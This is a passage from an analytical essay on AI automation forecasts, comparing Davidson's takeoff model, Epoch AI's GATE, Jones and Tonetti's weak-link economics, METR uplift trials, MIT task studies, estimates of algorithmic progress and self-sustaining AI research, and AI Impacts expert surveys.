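| 6 | 12 | 4.8 | 16.8 |

The requirement for full automation stays fixed, so a wider gap means that AI becomes useful earlier and has longer to speed up research and attract money. Between the first row and the last, the interval grows by about three years, while full automation comes almost five years sooner. Some inputs therefore delay full automation even though Davidson labels them "aggressive" for shortening the interval.

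Sorting the 10,000 runs by gap might not reveal this, because runs with wide gaps also tend to have high training requirements. Those requirements delay full automation, which could hide the effect of the gap itself.

Davidson's report doesn't include an equivalent ranking for the arrival date, but he mentions several effects on that date in passing. The last row below comes from a review of his report posted on the forum LessWrong.

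| Change | Effect on the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, median of all runs | 2043 to 2034 |
| Requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³, gap from 4 to 3 | 2044 to 2038 |
| Requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹, gap from 4 to 6 | 2044 to 2050 |
| No speed-up from partial automation | About 6 years later |
| AI can make up for less training by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier |
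| Software improves faster than one doubling every 2.5 years | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Larger penalty for research in parallel | 2040 to 2045 |

The starting dates differ because some rows use the median of all runs and others use a single run with different settings. Still, in the first three rows, a tenfold change in the training requirement shifts the date by about two years. The requirement is also the most uncertain input, so it probably matters most for the date as well as for the interval.

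### The 2025 rerun

A forecaster updated two of the model's inputs in a 2025 LessWrong post. The first was the growth of effective compute, originally set at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer data on chips and algorithms implied about 12-fold.

The second was the training requirement, which the forecaster estimated from current systems instead of brains. The best models of late 2024 had used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ FLOP, and the forecaster guessed that they could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's best guess, full automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation. Starting from 2.5%, about 5.3 orders of magnitude remained, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

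| Full automation in the main scenario | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years when growth is slow but only about six when it is fast, because fast growth covers the difference between the two requirements in less time. The new requirement also depends heavily on the 2.5% figure, which the forecaster admits is hard to support with data. Any value from 1% to 10% is reasonable, according to the post.

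The headline date of about 2030 appears to be the average of three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. It isn't the median of a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster calculated each scenario's yearly figures in spreadsheets, without the economic feedback that distinguishes the Full Takeoff Model from simpler models.

In the earliest scenario, AI does more than a third of AI research tasks in 2025 and everything by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure looks fairly accurate. Kwa estimated 25% to 50% for January 2026, well above the 10% for the end of 2025 in the rerun's central scenario. But Kwa inferred his figure from how much AI speeds people up, while the rerun used Davidson's stricter definition, so the two may not measure the same thing.

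The second part has failed, unless the last few months of 2026 are extraordinary. In August, Kokotajlo still did not expect AI to replace an AI company's coders until 2028, and that is a much easier milestone.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes giving AI agents three tasks from the researcher's own job in February. One task was to rebuild the website that runs GATE, using the paper and the original site. The agent produced a working page, but its growth figures were far too low. Another agent copied an article onto a publishing platform but invented the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of the year.

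If the last tasks are harder to automate than the assumed curve allows, we would expect a scenario to get about the first third right and the rest wrong. Kwa's figure could also be too high.

### GATE, where a planner chooses the investment

Davidson describes his assumptions about investment as "hacky", because spending speeds up once people recognize AI's economic potential. In GATE, investment depends on its expected return. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, choosing the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, so the planner buys them gradually.

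The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. *GATE* counts the AI at work on each task in "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = computing power used on the task ÷ computing power needed to match one person

A larger training run leaves fewer chips to run digital workers today, but it lets AI do new tasks and reduces the compute needed for the hardest ones. The planner can also run a smaller model with more compute per task, up to a limit.

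*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50% to 70% of them. In the default run, AI can therefore do roughly a third of tasks in 2027. The announcement of *GATE* describes the growth from automation as arriving over roughly a decade, which suggests full automation around the mid-2030s.

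Potlogea and Ho, who work on the model, call this run's 2027 figure extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of the Empiricrafting podcast picked it out as the paper's boldest claim. Epoch AI says the outputs aren't its forecasts, recommends using the model for general patterns rather than exact numbers, and warns that some settings cause calculation errors.

Much of the problem is that the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. This makes sense for someone who knows that full automation is coming, because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brings full automation forward by one year, it pays for itself even if AI captures only half of those wages. Actual investors were far less certain, and the Stargate project planned to spend $500 billion in total. Because the model's date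 depends on investment that never happened, it is probably too early.

Potlogea and Ho tested how much the results depend on the model's optimistic assumptions. They made it harder for a surplus on one task to offset a shortage on another, and growth usually still took off within the first five years. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another. With all three, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. The first two obstacles together cut initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%.

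These tests mostly examine growth at a given level of automation, so they are less informative about the date. *GATE* also explains that the true automation curve reaches 100% in every run, so the investors' doubts about full automation are always mistaken, and no run has automation stalling at 60% for decades.

The announcement of *GATE* claims that, even on conservative assumptions, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But the model makes the date earlier by treating software as a perfect substitute for workers in physical jobs, which would require robots. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, and this makes its projected growth slower.

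### Whether a few hard tasks hold back the rest

Many economists expect much slower change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most detailed version of the argument, which treats tasks as links in a chain:

Y = (sum of Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can make up for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks produce 2 units, total output is 1. Even if the first task's output then grows without limit, total output can't rise above 2.

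Software makes up about 2% of American output, so at the same elasticity even infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

Jones and Tonetti support their model with historical evidence. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their later productivity growth would have disappeared. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 87%, because productivity is only one source of economic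 growth.

They then run the model forward twice. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

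Their results conflict with Davidson's less directly than the dates suggest, because they forecast incomes and he forecasts what AI could do. In their fast case, the explosion begins only when machines take over the last tasks, so 2060 is the closest their paper comes to a date for full automation.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But the models of Davidson and Epoch AI contain weak links too, and their elasticities aren't very different. If AI does a share x of tasks in unlimited quantities and people move freely to the others, output can rise by a factor of at most (1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ)):

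| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0.5 | GATE's default, σ ≈ 0.61 | Davidson's best guess, σ ≈ 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 100 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 120,000 | 1,000,000 |

Weak links considerably limit how productive an economy can become, but at σ = 0.5 an economy in which AI did 90% of tasks could still become up to 100 times as productive. Growth of 2.5% in 2075 must therefore result largely from assuming that machines take over tasks slowly, as they have in the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the economists' fastest case, while the blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

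The main disagreement is whether AI will spread through the remaining tasks as fast as past machines did or as fast as effective compute grows. Neither side's model can settle this, because Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace from decades without anything like current AI, while Davidson and Epoch AI derive it from a training requirement that nobody has tested.

Weak links should also delay AI's arrival less than they delay its effect on incomes. If partial automation didn't speed up research or investment, the Full Takeoff Model's date would be only about six years later, because human investment would keep effective compute growing.

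Potlogea and Ho reply to the economists that growth stayed fast despite every bottleneck they added, and that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is assuming the conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of fast growth once AI can do most tasks, but it doesn't address the possibility that the last tasks take far longer to automate than the curve implies.

The Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate the job takes that possibility more seriously. Once AI can write good podcast questions, the hard part becomes asking follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so a forecaster who lists the tasks in a job and estimates when AI will be able to do each one will tend to predict the job's automation too early.

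### Other arguments for later dates

The LessWrong review that raised the penalty for parallel research offers five arguments for later dates. Its author presented them to Davidson, who encouraged publication. The argument for a higher penalty is the easiest to assess, because it changes an input the model already has. According to the review, research suggests that adding researchers speeds up progress less than Davidson assumed, which is why the higher penalty delays the forecast date by five years.

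Another argument is that automation may add less to output than the model predicts, because a company may replace a worker with AI that produces less if the AI is cheap enough to raise profits. The review suggests that a predicted doubling of output might turn out to be a rise of only 50%. That would leave less money for chips and research, which would weaken the feedback from automation. In total, this feedback brings the date forward by about six years, so weakening it should delay the date by less than that.

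The model also has no input for data. The review lists copyright lawsuits, publishers who withdraw their material, and AI-written text that degrades the web as a source of training data. Davidson acknowledges the omission but thinks it could make the model's dates either too early or too late, depending on how quickly companies can produce more data. *GATE* also leaves out data, and its developers say this could make their dates too early.

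The argument about common sense has held up least well. The review claimed in 2023 that language models showed no evidence of abstract reasoning, and that more compute wouldn't fix this without a new kind of method. By early 2026, as an Epoch AI article notes, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark built from realistic job tasks. The agent failures described in the same article show that reliability on messy work was still a problem, but that is a narrower claim than the review's.

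The review's last argument is that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would delay progress by about 20 months. It cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a full-scale invasion a 40% chance by 2035. If every run with an invasion had the full delay, the average date would be eight months later. The median would move by a different amount, depending on how often the date came before the invasion.

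## What has been measured about the inputs that matter most

Nobody has directly measured automation slowness or diminishing returns, the two inputs that affect Kwa's median date most. Researchers have measured how often AI completes a task and how much time it saves people, and they have estimated how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls. Estimating the two inputs from these results requires further assumptions, and the estimates depend heavily on them.

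### Kwa's straight line

The automation fraction can't keep rising in a straight line, because it stops at 100%, but its logit can. The logit of a fraction f is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(f) = ln(f / (1 − f))

The logit of the automation fraction is negative below 50%, 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. In METR's model, the logit rises by the same amount every year as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate, so measurements of the automation fraction at two different dates are enough to determine the whole line.

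Kwa's rough check used two guesses, at most 20% for January 2025 and 37.5% for January 2026, which are logits of −1.39 and −0.51. At that pace of 0.88 a year, the remaining 5.11 logits to 99% take 5.8 years. Other starting figures give very different answers:

| Years from January 2026 to 99% | 10% in January 2025 | 20% in January 2025 | 30% in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% in January 2026 | 5.2 | 19.8 | never |
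| 37.5% in January 2026 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| 44% in January 2026 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 50% in January 2026 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

With the earlier reading held at 20%, Kwa's range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 gives estimates from almost 20 years (at 25%) down to 3.3 years (at 50%). The slope depends on the difference between two uncertain readings, so when they are close, a small error in either one changes it a lot. An error in the later reading affects the estimate in two ways, because a lower figure makes the slope shallower and also means more progress remains.

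If Kwa is right that 20% is a ceiling, any error in the earlier reading would make the line steeper and the date earlier. But the line doesn't account for the slowdown in chips and staff after 2029 that Kwa assumes in the model.

### Uplift among developers

Kwa suggests uplift trials as one way to measure today's automation fraction, f. In his model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so the odds, f/(1 − f), equal uplift minus 1, and f is the share of working time that AI saves. A trial in which AI saves 20% of working time points to an automation fraction of 20%, provided that people spend no time on the tasks they hand over.

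In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The formula that equates the automation fraction with time saved would give −19%, which makes no sense. It leaves out the hours that people spend instructing AI and checking its work.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers listed each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both central estimates lie below Kwa's range for January 2026.

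METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks they are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the keenest users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some participants ran several agents at once while working on something else, so it is hard to tell how long each task took.

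Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. If this multiplier measures uplift, the automation fraction was 29% to 50%, close to Kwa's range. The median multiplier for speed was higher, at 3, probably because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, AI may save days of programming on an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

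There are good reasons to discount the survey. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

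The same respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. In logits, that is a rise of 1.2 over the past year and only 0.4 over the next. Either they expect automation to slow sharply, or people asked about next year just add a little to this year's number. I'd tentatively guess the second.

Trials can also compare one AI with another, so that no participant has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If AI like Opus 4.6 did 37.5% of such work, a further 1.8-fold speed-up implies that AI like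 Fable 5 does 65%. That is an increase of 1.14 logits, more than the rise on Kwa's line over a whole year, though both models date from 2026.

AI is unusually well suited to making a script run faster, though, because the result is a number that anyone can check. For ordinary programming, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the opposite result. It also notes that the earlier field experiments couldn't show what a better model adds, because they only compared having AI with not having it.

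Faster coding doesn't guarantee more software either. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with later ones. Developers wrote more code, but finished software didn't increase as much because people still had to review the code. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, code output rose by 30% and the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7 to 10.5 days, with no statistically significant rise in completed software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study that found a similar pattern.

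Suppose a team spends 40% of its hours writing code and 20% reviewing it. If AI halves the writing time, it saves 20% of all hours. If the extra code then makes reviewing take 50% longer, the team loses half of that saving. A trial that timed only the writing would measure an uplift of 2, but the team's overall uplift would be about 1.1.

Studies of developer productivity don't agree on what to time or count. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in the literature, with a typical study using five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple figure that holds across settings.

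### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest body of evidence on the wider economy comes from MIT. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. This produced 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples of them. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits.

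Across all models, 60% of answers reached that standard, 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% beat one. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and those of late 2025 succeeded on just over 70%. If that trend continues, the researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task, and near-perfect results at average-worker quality by 2035. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they had projected 80% to 95% by 2029, based on far fewer grades.

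Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, from a base of 60%. The equivalent drop is about 26 points on the software tasks behind METR's time horizons. Neither very short tasks nor mistakes in people's time estimates seems to be enough to explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers.

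Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters is a rise of about 0.35 logits a year, roughly 40% of Kwa's 0.88. But AI's success rate can differ from the fraction of tasks it can automate. If AI gets every task right 70% of the time, an employer who needs 90% reliability can't hand over any of them.

A slow rise in success rates can produce a fast rise in automation. In mid-2024, the fitted success rate was 67% for the shortest tasks in the study and 44% for the longest. If success rates rise by 0.35 logits a year, the shortest tasks reach 90% in 2028 and the longest in 2031. If a task counts as automated once AI succeeds 90% of the time, the automated fraction goes from almost none to almost all in under three years. Tasks differ in more than length, so the dates would really be more spread out, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

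The study's design both helped and hindered the models. Every prompt contained all the information needed, which somebody at work would have to gather. But the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer and couldn't open files or use software, so the results are weak evidence about agents. The researchers consider their projection a fast scenario because it assumes that growth in computing power won't slow.

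They also found that larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. This hints that more chips and better algorithms aren't quite interchangeable, although the simulations treat them as interchangeable sources of effective compute.

### What the slopes imply for automation slowness

Dividing the yearly growth of effective compute by the yearly rise in logits gives automation slowness. With the 13-fold growth that Kwa assumes for early 2026, or 2.565 in natural-log units, the evidence so far gives:

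| Basis | Logits a year | Automation slowness, 1/v |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's inputs (uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months) | 1.66 | 1.5 |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.20 | 2.1 |
| Kwa's two guesses | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| METR's survey, expected for the next year | 0.41 | 6.3 |
| MIT success rates, mid-2024 to late 2025 | 0.35 | 7.3 |

Kwa's prior range is 1.5 to 4.2, so these figures don't narrow it. The two at the bottom lie outside it, but neither is a good reason to widen the range for AI research, because one is a guess about the future and the other measures success on office tasks without tools. The MIT figure deserves more weight in a forecast about the whole economy, where Kwa's range is probably too narrow.

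### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies can see much more of this than outsiders can, and some have begun to publish what they see. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Those figures aren't automation fractions, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads and their time isn't all free for other tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If the figures were automation fractions, the logit would have risen by at least 3.5 in six months, and at that pace the fraction would pass 99% by about June 2027.

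The larger problem is that an automation fraction requires a fixed list of tasks, and a company's work changes as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a team carries on exactly as before while Claude runs extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. If those experiments make up 26% of the new total, Claude leads 26% of the work but has automated none of the original tasks. The share of work that AI leads can also understate automation. If an AI does half the steps in every project but is never in charge, the automation fraction is 50% and the share it leads is zero.

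Other company figures have similar gaps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and think the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported is very likely too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which reflects how much compute the company now devotes to AI help but doesn't measure the benefit.

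### How fast software improves

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, crediting better algorithms with the improvement in AI that extra computing power can't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore affects the estimate, and those figures have been uncertain for models released since 2024.

Published estimates also count different things. Some cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Others cover the whole process, including the later training that makes a model useful. Cunningham and colleagues list the main ones, and the last column puts each into the hand calculation for Kwa's model, with slowness at its midpoint:

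| What the estimate counts | Yearly gain | Years from January 2026 to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 10.7 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5x | 7.8 |
| Pretraining, all sizes together | 3x | 7.1 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 6.6 |
| Kwa's assumption | 5x | 5.7 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10x | 4.5 |

It also matters whether an estimate tracks the best models or the cost of matching an older one. That cost falls very quickly, partly because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique that doesn't help anyone build a model better than the current best.

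The spread of dates in the table is somewhat misleading because the table holds slowness fixed. A forecaster who infers slowness from past automation has to change it along with the rate of algorithmic progress. If the logit rose by 0.88 in a year while software improved threefold instead of fivefold, each unit of effective compute must have automated more, so slowness is 2.3 instead of 2.9 and the date stays at 5.8 years. The rate of algorithmic progress then matters only if growth in effective compute is about to change, for instance because chips become scarce.

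The gap between small and large models in the table also suggests that new algorithms may mostly help large training runs. If so, software can't keep improving without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too. In Kwa's model, where the two simply multiply, the same advance would raise effective compute a hundredfold. The truth is probably somewhere between, since developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were building large runs.

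### Evidence on diminishing returns

No experiment measures β, but growth rates give a rough estimate. For software to grow steadily, research production has to grow β times as fast as software. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a closely related number, the return to research, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1.

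In Kwa's model research effort has a combined exponent of 0.8 to 1. Taking the middle, β is 0.9 divided by the return to research:

| Yearly software gain | Return to research | β |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 3x | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5x | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 0.43 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress is enough to cover most of Kwa's prior range for β, which is 0.3 to 1. His assumption of fivefold software growth gives 0.61, close to the middle of that range. The economists' assumption of threefold growth gives 0.9, which delays his median to 2034. Slower software growth goes with a higher β here, and a simulation that varies β while holding growth at fivefold leaves out that link.

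The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Each year, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's AI chips grew 3.3-fold, but outsiders don't know how companies split their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents. If effort only doubled each year while software tripled, β would be 0.57.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, offers a more direct test. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed, but stressed that the number is very uncertain. β could be estimated by comparing the work behind early and late gains, but not from this average alone. After a 33-fold improvement, another 1% should take about 3 times as much research as it did at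 the start if β is 0.3, about 10 times if it is 0.65, and 33 times if it is 1. The result would still apply only to one small model, whose easy gains may have run out sooner than they will elsewhere.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Both quantities matter because AI now helps improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether that feedback is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

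Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index and makes research x% more productive. With a return to research of 1, algorithms eventually become about x% more efficient. Multiplying effective compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so x% more efficiency adds about 0.065x points. If x is 15, the first point leads to about one more, and the process can sustain itself. If x is below 15, each gain is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades.

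To estimate the actual figure, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the earlier model gave no uplift and use the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for recent models. That works out to an uplift of about 9% per point, so each point leads to slightly less than 0.6 of another. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

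The conclusion depends on the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress. Repeating the calculation with the other estimates gives the following, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining:

| Yearly software gain | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5x | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 10x | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With tenfold progress and an uplift of 4, AI passes the threshold in the economists' formula. Together, these values are probably too high. The economists regard the 4x as inflated, and research as a whole gains less than an engineer does because it also needs chips. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did.

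Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic research. The paper recommends a randomised trial of what extra capability adds, and METR's November pilot is close to one. A speed-up of 1.8 would meet the 15% threshold if Fable 5 scored less than about four points above Opus 4.6 and the rest of AI research resembled making one script run faster, but the second condition doesn't hold.

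METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's findings that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the change. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is large. It doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding chips and staff over the same period and redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

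If effective compute were growing twice as fast as Kwa assumes, his hand calculation at middle slowness would give 2.8 years to reach 99% instead of 5.7. The ends of METR's confidence interval give 4.4 and 1.9 years.

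## Expert surveys, and how the wording of the question moves the date

Survey respondents can draw on knowledge that no model contains, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey, two questions that sound almost the same produced dates of 2047 and 2116.

### From three answers to a curve

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It polled authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each milestone, a respondent gives three points on a probability curve, in one of two formats:

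- With fixed probabilities, the respondent names the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.
- With fixed years, the respondent gives the chance that it will have happened within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

A random draw decides the format. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent keeps the same one throughout, to avoid confusion.

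AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. The distribution's cumulative curve rises from zero towards 100%, and two numbers determine its shape and scale. Three answers rarely lie exactly on such a curve, so AI Impacts uses the curve that comes closest to them. It averages everyone's curves year by year, and the headline date is the year the average reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents put the even-chance date 10, 20 and 100 years away. If each thinks that the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens, the average curve after t years is

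P(t) = 1 − (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/100)) / 3

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 23 years, fairly close to the middle respondent's 20. The mean of the three dates is 43 years. If the third respondent had answered 1,000 years instead of 100, the averaged curve would reach 50% after 28 years and the mean would rise to 343, so averaging the curves limits the effect of extreme answers.

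A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so even a respondent who thinks the milestone may never happen is given a curve on which it does. Other ways of fitting and combining the answers are also reasonable, and AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on analysing the answers.

The date depends on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. After the 2016 survey, Grace reported that people asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of this within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the yearly chance is constant, 30% within 40 years implies an even chance after about 78 years, roughly double the first group's wait, although both groups were considering the same event. The headline date averages over the two formats, so it can differ from what either group would have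 chosen.

### Every task, or every occupation

The two milestones come from the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put high-level machine intelligence in 2047 and full automation of labour in 2116.

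| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years | Wait for occupations ÷ wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The rows are reasonably comparable, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. The gap has almost halved since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Relative to the remaining wait, the gap has grown slightly.

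In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and coauthors also give the dates for a 10% chance, which are 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. That gap is only ten years, but counting from 2023, the wait for occupations is again about three and a half times as long as the wait for tasks.

The order of the dates is odd, as is the gap between them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do every job, and the occupation date should be the same or earlier. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asked whether researchers really expect AI to surpass people at everything and then make no difference for several generations, including two in which AI does the AI research.

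Perhaps no respondent expects both dates, since AI Impacts gives each question to a random part of its sample and the two dates needn't come from the same people. The random assignment also rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that one question happened to reach more sceptical researchers.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the later dates given for occupations. Before the occupation question, respondents estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. By the time they reach "all occupations", they have a hard case in mind and have already given several dates that their answer should exceed. No such questions come before the task question, so respondents who read "every task" may well picture ordinary ones.

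Also, only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains some of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. A smooth curve through the two published occupation dates gives about a 16% chance for occupations by 2047, against 50% for tasks. To account for that gap, respondents would have to think a disruption about 67% likely before 2047, even if any disruption stopped automation for good.

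People may also think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A surgeon has to notice which task comes next and take responsibility for the result, and respondents could overlook both when they consider tasks one by one. AI Impacts still considers the size of the gap unexplained, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). An experiment could separate the first explanation from the others by asking some respondents to name a very hard task before they answer the task question.

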